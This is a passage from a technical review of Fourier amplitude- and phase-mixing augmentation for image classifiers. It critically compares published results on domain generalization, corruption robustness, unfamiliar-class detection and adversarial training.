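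Training on altered images is therefore like training on the average features with a penalty for unstable scores. The penalty is easier to read in a simplified case, in which the features vary independently and $\mathbf{H}$ takes its value at the average. If feature $d$ has variance $v_d$ and its weights to the class scores are $w_d$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d v_d\,w_d^\top \mathbf{H}\,w_d.$$

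A network can lower it by shrinking the weights of the features that vary most.

Xu and colleagues then assume that the features divide into two groups: phase-based features, which mixing changes by less than a small amount ζ, and amplitude-based features, which mixing changes by more than ε, where ε ≥ ζ. They conclude that the weights of the amplitude-based features go to zero, so the classifier relies more on phase.

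The expansion is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A penalty shrinks weights but does not necessarily reduce them to zero. If a feature helps identify the class, as colour helps identify a tiger, keeping it lowers the first term of the loss.

The division into two groups is also doubtful, because most useful features depend on both amplitude and phase. For example, subtracting the first pixel from the second gives a simple edge detector. Its value is 4 on the row [0, 4, 0, 0], 2.5 on the half-mixed row and 1 on the fully swapped row. This feature carries information about shape, but the penalty would count it as amplitude-based because its value varies greatly with the amplitudes. The position of the brightest pixel stays the same in all three rows, but a network has to combine several pixels to compute it.

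Kim, Kim and Lee's experiment with swapped spectra gives some evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50 lacks a large group of phase-based features, because it recognised very few hybrids by their phase. That network had not trained on mixed amplitudes, so training on them might still create such features. But Xu and colleagues hold the features fixed and change only the weights of the last layer, so their argument does not cover how a network would learn them.

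The expansion also applies to random colour changes or blur, giving a penalty on whatever features those alterations disturb. This fits the results for donors, since random rescaling and same-domain donors also vary the amplitudes. A more defensible conclusion is that amplitude mix discourages features that change when amplitudes change. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how useful those features would have been in the new domain. On Office-Home, strong mixing evidently removed too much useful information.

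### Mixing phase as well

*Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (Xu and Tian, 2023) keeps the amplitude mix and the teacher but sometimes mixes phase too, depending on whether the two images share a domain and a class. The last column is an estimate for PACS, assuming random pairs, three equal-sized source domains and seven equal-sized classes.

| Domains | Classes | Mix amplitude | Mix phase | Share of pairs |
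|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No | Yes | 5% |
| Same | Different | No | Yes | 29% |
| Different | Same | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Different | Different | Yes | No | 57% |

The method mixes the phases of two images to blend their content, and blends their labels accordingly, as in mixup. It leaves amplitudes unmixed within a domain, where they are expected to be similar. When both the domain and the class differ, it mixes only amplitudes, because mixing phase as well produces images too chaotic to learn from. More than half of random pairs would differ in both and so be treated as in FACT.

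The label formulas are unreliable. According to the text, pairs that differ in both domain and class keep the original label, but the formula blends the two labels. Elsewhere, the formulas give the first image's phase the weight $1-\lambda$ but its label the weight $\lambda$, which is the wrong way round.

Averaging phases also has a problem that averaging amplitudes does not, because phases are angles and the formula averages them as plain numbers. Phases of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but their plain average is 0°, which puts the wave in nearly the opposite position. If two images have unrelated phases, their phases differ numerically by more than 180° at about a quarter of frequencies, and a half-and-half average puts each of these waves 180° from the correct midpoint.

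Even so, the method scored slightly higher than FACT. Xu and Tian report 88.55 on PACS with ResNet-50, against 87.88 for FACT in their comparison and 88.15 in the original FACT paper. The method scored 66.75 on Office-Home, against 66.56 for FACT, and 82.1 on Digits-DG, against 81.5.

They then changed one entry of the rule at a time on PACS. The eight variants scored between 87.75 and 88.32, and no single change altered the score by more than 0.8 points. The worst variant mixed phase as well as amplitude for pairs that differ in both respects. Mixing amplitudes within a domain lowered the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points, whereas Xu and colleagues had found donors from the same domain as useful as any others. The details of the rule remain uncertain because these effects are small and each variant was run only three times.

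### Tests by other groups

The results so far come from the people who designed the methods. Kim, Li and Hospedales (2023) tested FACT and amplitude mix in *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* with DomainBed, a standard test procedure with common rules for data splits and tuning. They used ResNet-50 on five benchmarks, including VLCS (photographs from four older collections), TerraIncognita (wildlife camera images from different places) and the much larger DomainNet.

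| Training | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| Mixup between domains | 84.6 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| Amplitude mix alone | 84.7 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
| FACT | 86.4 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 42.6 | 63.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
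| Amplitude mix with SWAD | 88.1 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 66.8 |
| FACT with SWAD | 88.1 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 66.8 |

Amplitude mix alone beat ordinary training by half a point on PACS but did worse on the other four datasets. FACT gained 2.2 points on PACS and also lost on the other four. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, raised the average by 2.7 points without a Fourier transform. Adding amplitude mix or FACT to SWAD changed the average by 0.1 points.

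This is the strongest evidence against amplitude mix as a general remedy, but the comparison is not entirely even. Kim, Li and Hospedales took the scores for ordinary training, mixup and SWAD from earlier papers and ran the amplitude methods themselves, as baselines for their own method. Too large an η could also explain part of the 3.6-point loss on Office-Home. Still, PACS was one of the benchmarks on which Xu and colleagues developed FACT, and it is the only one of the five where FACT clearly helped. Sketches and paintings differ from photographs in ways that amplitudes describe fairly well, but a different camera location also changes the background, the animals' poses and how often each species appears.

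*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains on two datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world domain shifts. In iWildCam, a network identifies animals at new camera locations, and in Camelyon17 it detects tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. The researchers compared no mixing with blending whole images and with mixing amplitudes in a square part of the spectrum.

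| Fine-tuning | iWildCam, F1 score | Camelyon17, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4 |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8 |
| Amplitudes only | 34.2 | 95.3 |

(The F1 score combines missed animals and false identifications, and here it gives every species equal weight.)

The blended images kept the first image's label, whereas mixup blends the labels too. A slide without a tumour could therefore contain a faint tumour from another slide and still be labelled healthy, which may explain the fall to 69.8. Amplitude mixing avoids most of this problem because it doesn't use the second slide's phase. Camelyon17 also suits amplitude mixing because hospitals stain their slides differently, and the zero-frequency amplitudes of an image encode its average colour.

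These networks were pretrained on data that included unlabelled images from the target domains, which domain generalization does not allow. All the results in the table share this advantage, so the gain from mixing amplitudes is still informative, but it might be larger or smaller without such pretraining.

In *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same group compared the published methods with its own new method, which uses the network's gradients to decide how strongly to mix each frequency. On iWildCam, FACT was the best of the general-purpose methods, with 34.7. On Camelyon17, semantic-aware mixup was the best of these, with 92.2, only 0.8 points above fine-tuning without augmentation. The group's simpler amplitude mixing had scored 95.3, so the gain evidently depends a good deal on implementation and training. Its scores for FACT and semantic-aware mixup on PACS, Office-Home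 and Digits-DG were slightly lower than the published ones.

They also tried semantic-aware mixup on two newer architectures. The CNN ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 85.3 on PACS and 73.7 on Office-Home, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 85.4 and 63.8. They report no ConvNeXt or ViT trained without augmentation on these benchmarks, so we can't tell how much the mixing contributed. Both PACS scores are about 3 points lower than Xu and Tian's result with the older ResNet-50, and the ViT's Office-Home score is lower than their result with a ResNet-18. Training details may therefore have mattered more than architecture.

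FACT is also slower than its simple formula suggests. In a timing test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a training step took 63 milliseconds with FACT, 48 with semantic-aware mixup and about 25 with either mixup or no augmentation. FACT also needed more than twice as much memory as training without augmentation. Most of the extra time and memory probably comes from the additional images and the teacher, since a fast Fourier transform takes little compute.

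Recent methods tend to combine amplitude changes with other techniques. *FOUND* applies amplitude mix, with η = 1, to half of its training images for object detection. *SemAlign* (2026) addresses domain generalization with few labels and swaps in amplitudes from a stored bank. In its step-by-step comparison, adding the swaps raised average accuracy from 78.3 to 79.5, and the complete method reached 81.8.

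## Recombining whole spectra to resist image corruptions

Noise, blur and fog can damage images from any domain, and someone training a network rarely knows which of these will affect its inputs. Chen and colleagues designed Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR) for this problem. Amplitude mix moves an image's amplitudes part of the way towards those of another image, but APR replaces them entirely and keeps only the image's phase.

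### Amplitudes from another image or from the same one

The pair version, APR-P, is amplitude mix with λ fixed at 1, so a training image takes the complete amplitude spectrum of another. The program makes a shuffled copy of each batch and swaps amplitudes between the batch and the copy. Each new image keeps the label of the image that supplied its phase. The network trains on both the swapped images and the ordinary ones.

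The single-image version, APR-S, makes two differently altered copies of one image $x$, called $S(x)$ and $\tilde{S}(x)$, and combines the phase of one with the amplitudes of the other:

$$x^{\text{single}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{S}(x))\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(S(x))}\big).$$

Both copies show the same object, so the label is clear. The alterations come from AugMix, an earlier augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image and penalises the network if its predictions for them differ. They include rotating, shearing and shifting the image, reducing its number of brightness levels, and inverting its brightest pixels. Chen and colleagues left out AugMix's changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these might resemble the test corruptions.

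APR-S usually changes the amplitudes much less than APR-P does. Shifting a copy leaves its amplitudes almost the same, and rotating it mainly rotates its spectrum by the same angle. The combined version, APR-SP, trains with both kinds of image.

Besides the example of the revolver with a jigsaw's amplitudes, Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for preferring phase, but it doesn't show that phase holds more of an image's structure than amplitude does. Each entry of the DFT combines two contrasts between the image's brightness under a wave's light stripes and its brightness under the dark stripes, one for the cosine version of the wave and one for the sine version. Chen and colleagues conclude that phase encodes the image's structure because it depends on these two contrasts, but amplitude depends on them too.

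### Training on swapped images alone

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) provide better evidence in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on different versions of CIFAR-10 and tested each on ordinary and corrupted test images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Training images | Label | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
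|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Own | 94.1 | 85.2 |
| Phase-only | Own | 87.2 | 81.5 |
| Swapped | Phase donor's | 92.7 | 86.5 |
| Swapped | Amplitude donor's | 51.7 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary and swapped (APR-P) | Phase donor's | 93.8 | 87.4 |

A network trained only on amplitude-swapped images, which people find hard to recognise, still classified 92.7% of ordinary images correctly. This is good evidence that phase contains most of the information a network needs to classify CIFAR-10 images, and that a network can learn to use it when the amplitudes are irrelevant.

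The network trained on the amplitude donor's labels did much worse, but its 51.7% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The phase in its training images came from unrelated pictures, so it must have learned from the amplitudes. When the test images were corrupted, it lost about 12% of its correct answers, compared with 7% for the network trained on the phase donor's labels. These results give some support to the idea that evidence from amplitude is useful but fragile.

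Chen and colleagues got a similar result by giving a ResNet-18 two outputs, one for the class of the image that supplied the phase and one for the class of the image that supplied the amplitude. As they gave more weight to the phase output, accuracy rose, especially on corrupted images.

### Error on corrupted images

Chen and colleagues tested APR on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the mean error of four CNNs, as a percentage.

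| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| APR-P | 19.7 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| APR-S | 12.2 | 36.8 |
| APR-SP | 10.0 | 33.9 |

APR-SP cut the error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C by almost two thirds. It also lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 4.7%.

APR-S alone reaches 12.2%, so most of that gain does not depend on swapping amplitudes between pairs of images. But APR-S applies AugMix's operations, such as rotation and shearing, before it exchanges any amplitudes, and these could improve robustness on their own. Separating the two effects would require training a network on the altered images without the exchange, which Chen and colleagues do not report in their main experiments or appendix.

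Tan and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Standard | 86.0 |
| APR-P | 87.4 |
| AugMix's operations, no exchange | 88.5 |
| APR-S | 90.0 |
| APR-SP | 90.1 |

The borrowed operations account for 2.5 of the 4 points that APR-S gains, and exchanging amplitudes adds the other 1.5. Tan and colleagues found that adding pair swaps to APR-S raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while Chen and colleagues found a reduction of 2.2 points in mean error. These results are not directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues' standard network already classified 86% of corrupted images correctly, while Chen and colleagues' standard networks averaged 71%, which left more room for improvement.

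Pair swaps can also reduce accuracy on clean images when there are more classes. In *HybridAugment++*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) trained five CNNs on CIFAR-100 and found that APR-P lowered their average clean accuracy from 72.9% to 70.3%. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.7%. With APR-SP the average was 76.5%, almost the same as with APR-S alone, so the AugMix operations seem to more than make up for the accuracy lost with APR-P.

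On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 100 passes through the data. They also combined APR-SP with DeepAugment, which alters training images by passing them through randomly perturbed image-processing networks.

| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| APR-S | 24.5 | 70.5 |
| APR-P | 24.4 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| APR-SP | 24.4 | 65.0 |
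| DeepAugment | 26.3 | 63.1 |
| DeepAugment and APR-SP | 26.4 | 57.5 |

Here neither version of APR matched AugMix by itself, but the combination, APR-SP, beat it by 3.4 points. AugMix did better on clean images, lowering the error by 1.5 points while APR-SP raised it by 0.5. Adding APR-SP to DeepAugment gained a further 5.6 points, which suggests that the two methods protect against partly different kinds of damage.

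Results vary widely between corruptions, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives the error for each corruption relative to AlexNet's, ordered by how much APR-SP improved on standard training.

| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | APR-SP | Reduction with APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 82 | 67 | 54 | 28 |
| Fog | 75 | 67 | 49 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 65 | 55 | 24 |
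| Snow | 86 | 75 | 62 | 24 |
| Contrast | 79 | 58 | 57 | 22 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 66 | 61 | 19 |
| Frost | 81 | 72 | 62 | 19 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 68 | 16 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 70 | 68 | 14 |
| Brightness | 65 | 58 | 53 | 12 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 69 | 69 | 11 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 79 | 83 | 8 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 69 | 70 | 7 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 80 | 84 | 6 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 66 | 80 | 0 |

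APR-SP was much better than AugMix on noise, fog and snow. AugMix was better on every kind of blur except defocus, by as much as 14 points on zoom blur. This is probably because AugMix blends rotated and shifted copies of an image, which produces doubled and smeared edges somewhat like those of zoom blur.

### What blur does to the spectrum

Chen and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that common corruptions greatly change high-frequency amplitudes but barely affect phase. Such corruptions should therefore have little effect on a network that relies on phase. Simple calculations for blur and noise show where this argument holds.

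A blur that acts in the same way everywhere replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In the spectrum, this multiplies each entry by a number $K(u,v)$, the transform of the weights:

$$F_{\text{blurred}}(u,v)=K(u,v)\,F(u,v),$$

if pixels wrap around at the borders. When the weights are symmetric about the central pixel, $K$ is a real number. Where $K$ is positive, the blur changes only the amplitude. Where it is negative, the wave turns upside down, which is a phase shift of 180°. Where $K$ is zero, the wave disappears and its phase is lost.

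For example, averaging each pixel of the row [0, 3, 0, 0] with its two neighbours gives [1, 1, 1, 0]. The original row's transform is $3,-3j,-3,3j$ and the blurred row's is $3,-j,1,j$. Blurring weakens the waves at frequencies 1 and 3 without changing their phase, but it changes the coefficient at frequency 2 from $-3$ to $1$, which shifts that wave's phase by 180°.

A Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve, has a positive $K$ at every frequency, apart from small effects of cutting off the curve, so it doesn't change the phases. A blur along a uniform streak seven pixels long has a negative $K$ for waves between 3.5 and 7 pixels long along the streak, which swaps their crests and troughs. Defocus blur, which averages over a disc, also reverses waves in some frequency bands. The reversed waves are fainter than in the original photograph, which limits the harm.

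The other blurs in ImageNet-C do not fit the formula. Zoom blur averages copies of the image enlarged by different amounts, so it smears details further near the border than near the centre. Glass blur moves pixels within small neighbourhoods. Elastic distortion, though not a blur, also moves parts of the image. Since phase describes position, all three change the phases directly.

A loss of contrast reduces the amplitudes of an image's Fourier components but does not change their phases. Fog reduces the contrast of what lies behind it and adds a pale layer that varies slowly across the image, so much of its effect is on low frequencies.

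These calculations match much of the results, with noise as the main exception. APR-SP made large gains on contrast and fog, moderate gains on motion and defocus blur, and the smallest gains on corruptions that move or smear parts of an image by varying amounts. Training on images with altered amplitudes and intact phase does little to prepare a model for corrupted phase.

### What noise does to the spectrum

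Suppose every pixel receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Each entry of the noise's transform is a sum over all the pixels, weighted by a cosine for the real part and a sine for the imaginary part. The squares of these weights average one half, so each part has standard deviation

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{HW}{2}}.$$

(A few entries, including the zero-frequency term, have no imaginary part and are exceptions.)

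An entry of the original image can be drawn as an arrow of length $\mathcal{A}$, and the noise adds a short arrow in a random direction. The part of the short arrow that lies along the original changes the amplitude by about $s$. The part at right angles to it turns the original, which changes the phase by about

$$\frac{s}{\mathcal{A}}\ \text{radians},$$

as long as $s$ is much smaller than $\mathcal{A}$. Noise therefore disturbs amplitude and phase equally. If $s$ is a tenth of the amplitude, the amplitude typically changes by a tenth and the phase by a tenth of a radian, or about 6°.

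For a 224×224-pixel image and noise of 0.08 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $s$ is about 12.7. The phase of an entry with an amplitude of 127 shifts by about 0.1 radians. An entry whose amplitude is well below 12.7 ends up with an almost random phase.

Suppose the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and its amplitudes are inversely proportional to frequency. A wave that repeats 14 times across the frame has an amplitude of about 125, so the noise hardly changes its phase. The finest horizontal and vertical waves repeat 112 times and have an amplitude of about 16, so the noise shifts their phases by roughly 0.8 radians, or 45°. If the noise is five times stronger, waves that repeat more than about 28 times are weaker than the noise, and their phases are mostly lost.

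The claim that corruptions barely affect phase is thus correct for contrast changes and Gaussian blur, and fairly accurate for the low frequencies of a noisy image. It is wrong for the high frequencies of a noisy image, which are the ones Chen and colleagues discuss. Their evidence is a set of plots of the amplitude spectra of CIFAR-10 images with and without noise. The high-frequency amplitudes of noisy images form a separate cluster, while the low-frequency ones overlap with those of clean images. Chen and colleagues do not plot the phase, which should show a similar disturbance according to the calculation above.

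APR may help so much with noise because it teaches the network to rely on low frequencies, whose phase and amplitude both survive noise. Another possibility is that the ripples left by a full swap act as noise, and so train the network on something like noisy images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that adding noise to training images is particularly helpful against high-frequency corruptions.

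Chen and colleagues tested which frequencies matter by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, over a 33×33 grid of frequencies, and recording the errors of a Wide ResNet, a CNN with unusually many filters in each layer. After standard training, the network was robust to low-frequency waves but misclassified more than 80% of images with high-frequency ones. APR-P made it more robust at all frequencies, especially low and middle ones. APR-S helped at high frequencies but left the network sensitive at middle ones. These differences probably explain why combining the two versions works better than using either alone.

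These tests do not show that the networks had come to rely on phase. Adding a wave to an image usually changes both the phase and the amplitude at that frequency, so the networks became more tolerant of changes to both.

### Detecting unfamiliar classes

A network trained on ten classes assigns one of them to every image, even an image that shows none of them. It should be less confident about such images, so that a program can set them aside. Chen and colleagues suspect that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images because they rely on the amplitude spectrum, which can be similar for pictures of different things.

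To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and took its highest class probability as its confidence. They then measured how well this confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from those of six other test sets, including house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and CIFAR-100. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from another set. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%.

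| Training | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixup | 77.8 |
| Standard | 88.1 |
| Cutout, which masks a square of each image | 91.0 |
| APR-S | 91.3 |
| APR-P | 93.1 |
| CSI, designed for this task | 94.0 |
| APR-SP | 94.7 |

APR-P did better than APR-S here, whereas on CIFAR-10-C it did worse. Swaps between different images often pair the phase of one class with the amplitudes of another, which discourages the network from classifying images by their amplitudes. The result fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, although Cutout also raised the score by almost 3 points without using amplitudes from another image. On CIFAR-100, whose images are the most similar to those of CIFAR-10, APR-SP scored 89.5 and CSI scored 90.5.

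A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet improved from 40.9% to 62.3% on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects. The starting score is below chance because the collection's makers chose pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known classes. Any method that makes a network err differently from an ordinary ResNet-50 should therefore gain something on this test, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. A score of 62.3% is also too low for most practical purposes.

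### Adversarial attacks

Swapping amplitudes at random does not protect a network against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker calculates the most damaging change to an image. Tan and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which refines the change over many small steps. Accuracy under attack was 0.0% after standard training, 3.6% with APR-P and 0.9% with APR-SP.

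The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Chen and colleagues combined APR with a fast form of adversarial training that computes each example in a single step. They tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

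| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| With APR-P | 85.3 | 44.1 |
| With APR-S | 83.5 | 45.0 |
| With APR-SP | 84.3 | 45.7 |

The gain of 2.5 points is modest, but accuracy on clean images also rose, whereas defences against attacks often lower it. Yucel and colleagues list almost the same result for APR-SP, 45.4%.

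The benefit did not carry over to other forms of adversarial training when Tan and colleagues added APR to training with the stronger PGD attack and to TRADES, which penalises a network when an attack changes its predictions.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.8 | 44.4 |
| PGD training with APR-P | 65.5 | 44.7 |
| PGD training with APR-S | 83.7 | 43.6 |
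| TRADES | 82.5 | 43.1 |
| TRADES with APR-P | 85.8 | 33.9 |
| TRADES with APR-S | 85.2 | 30.8 |

With PGD training, APR-P did not change robustness but reduced clean accuracy by 17 points. With TRADES, both versions improved clean accuracy by about 3 points but reduced robustness by 9 to 12 points. Tan and colleagues ran these combinations as baselines for their own method, which takes amplitudes from adversarial examples, and may have tuned the baselines less carefully. Still, the results give little reason to use random swaps as a defence against attacks. *DAT* (2024), a later method for adversarial training, mixes amplitudes instead of replacing them, on the grounds that losing all the original amplitudes can make a network less robust.

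### Later comparisons

Other groups have reported much smaller gains on ImageNet-C than Chen and colleagues did. Yucel and colleagues list an mCE of 68.9 for APR-SP, while Chen and colleagues reported 65.0. The higher score puts APR-SP half a point behind AugMix instead of 3.4 points ahead. Yucel and colleagues used networks released by other researchers where they could, so their score probably comes from the released APR-SP network. The comparison may not be exact, because their AugMix scores are identical to those in the earlier paper and could come from different test code.

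HybridAugment adds the fine detail of one image to a blurred copy of another and keeps the blurred image's label. Unlike APR, it replaces the phase of the fine detail along with its amplitude. Its average error over five CNNs was 18.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 44.0% on CIFAR-100-C, against 19.1% and 47.0% for APR-P. Keeping the phase of the high frequencies is evidently not essential for robustness to corruptions.

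HybridAugment++ also swaps the amplitudes of the blurred part. Its strongest version combines changes to image pairs with changes to single images, as APR-SP does. Its error was 8.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 31.5% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 9.8% and 33.4% for APR-SP, and its mCE on ImageNet-C was 67.3. Training both methods with DeepAugment left almost no difference between them, with an mCE of 58.9 for HybridAugment++ and 59.1 for APR-SP.

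*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) tests APR-SP more broadly. Its own method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), adds a single wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. The resulting images look unnatural, so the network processes them with separate normalization layers to keep their statistics apart from those of ordinary images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) had already added such waves to AugMix and made a network much less sensitive to added waves of all frequencies.

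The table compares ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and three other tests. ImageNet-C̄ has ten corruptions not in ImageNet-C, ImageNet-3DCC has twelve that account for a scene's three-dimensional shape, and ImageNet-R consists of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes. PRIME, another augmentation method, randomly distorts images in space, colour and frequency.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C̄ mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy |
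|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 36.2 |
| APR-SP | 71.9 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 | 34.9 |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 33.0 |
| AFA | 76.5 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 38.1 |
| PRIME | 72.1 | 64.9 | 71.5 | 68.8 | 38.5 |
| APR-SP with AFA | 74.4 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 74.6 | 38.7 |
| PRIME with AFA | 74.5 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

APR-SP improved on standard training by 4 points on ImageNet-C, about a quarter of the improvement that Chen and colleagues reported. Clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points, compared with 0.5 in their results. APR-SP performed about as well as AugMix and clearly worse than AFA and PRIME. It also gained nearly 7 points on ImageNet-C̄, so its benefit is not limited to the 15 corruptions that researchers usually test.

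APR-SP did worse than standard training on the other two tests, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-3DCC includes effects that depend on distance from the camera. The ImageNet-R result is more surprising, because artworks differ from photographs in style, and if amplitude carries style, training with varied amplitudes should have helped. The loss of clean accuracy probably explains part of the result.

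AFA's success also counts against the idea that phase has to stay intact. AFA changes only one frequency in each colour channel, so most of the phase is unchanged, but it does not protect the phase at that frequency. AFA also lowered APR-SP's mCE on ImageNet-C by 6 points, so models trained with amplitude swaps are still quite sensitive to added waves.

Two studies from 2026 give more recent results, although neither includes APR. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) compared several ways of making networks robust. AugMix was the strongest of the existing methods, with an error of 36.9% on CIFAR-100-C against 52.6% for the baseline. VIPAug, which alters the phase of training images, had an error of 52.4%, about the same as the baseline. It also made little difference to a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.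 Adding noise to every training image in one of every few passes through the data improved all of these methods on both benchmarks.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ResNet-50 with old and new training recipes. With the old recipe, the network had an mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C, or 72.8 with AugMix. With a modern recipe, which includes stronger augmentation and better optimization, it had an mCE of 66.5 and a clean accuracy of 80.7%. ConvNeXt-Base, a newer CNN, had an mCE of 53.6 and a clean accuracy of 84.0%. The paper's own method, which favours the first-layer filters whose outputs change least under corruption, lowered ResNet-50's mCE further, to 61.5, but reduced its clean accuracy by about a point.

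The modern recipe therefore gives a ResNet-50 a lower mCE than APR-SP did in the 2024 comparison, and almost 9 points more clean accuracy. Adding APR-SP to the recipe might still help, as it did with DeepAugment, but the gain would probably be smaller than on the weakly augmented networks of 2021.

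## Amplitude changes chosen to mislead the model

Randomly mixing or swapping amplitudes produces many images that the network already classifies correctly, so it learns little from them. Several groups instead use the network's gradients to find amplitude changes that raise its loss, then train it on the resulting images.

Searching for the most harmful amplitude changes can raise the loss much more than making random changes of the same size. Suppose an image has $n$ independent amplitudes, each of which can move up or down by ε, and moving any one of them by one unit changes the loss by $g$. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about $\varepsilon g\sqrt{n}$. If every amplitude moves in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by $\varepsilon gn$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. A 32×32 greyscale image has 514 independent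 amplitudes, so the search would change the loss about 23 times as much as a typical random change. This estimate is only rough for real images, because some amplitudes affect the loss far more than others and the effects of large changes do not simply add up.

Training then becomes a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{A\in S(x)}\;\ell\Big(f_\theta\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(A\,e^{j\mathcal{P}(x)})\big),\,y\Big)\Big].$$

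Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, ℓ is its loss, and $S(x)$ is the set of allowed amplitude spectra for the image $x$. The inner maximisation selects the allowed amplitudes with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Adversarial training solves the same kind of problem with tiny changes to the pixels. Amplitude changes can be much larger, provided that the phase preserves the label.

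The limits on $S(x)$ matter as much as the search. Kim, Li and Hospedales point out that setting every amplitude to zero erases the image. An unlimited search could therefore make any network fail without helping it learn.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *When Neural Networks Fail to Generalize?*, search over the amplitudes directly. Their method, Spectral Adversarial Data Augmentation (SADA), is for trainers who have only one source domain. It starts by mapping the weaknesses of an ordinary network. For each frequency, it adds a wave to every training image, with a strength set by the average amplitude at that frequency, and records the error rate $M(u,v)$. It then alters each image's amplitudes in repeated steps of size δ:

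$$A\;\leftarrow\;A\left[1+\delta\,M\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A}\right)\right].$$

If the error rate at some frequency is 40%, each step raises or lowers that amplitude by 0.4δ times its current value. The search ends when the network's prediction changes or after a set number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tune the network on the original and altered images together, penalizing differences between its predictions for the two. Computing the error-rate map takes the most computation, about 500 passes through the training set for 32×32 images.

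### Generating a worst-case domain

Kim, Li and Hospedales train a second network to produce the amplitudes. Their method, Adversarial Generation of Fourier Amplitude (AGFA), works as follows:

1. Pass 100 random numbers through the generator to get an amplitude spectrum.
2. Pick a labelled source image and average the generated amplitudes with the image's own, using a random weight.
3. Combine the result with the image's phase, apply the inverse DFT and keep the label.
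4. Update the classifier to lower its loss on such images, then update the generator to raise it, and repeat.

The generator is a single linear layer. For a 224×224 colour image, it would have about 7.5 million weights, roughly a third as many as ResNet-50, and it is needed only during training.

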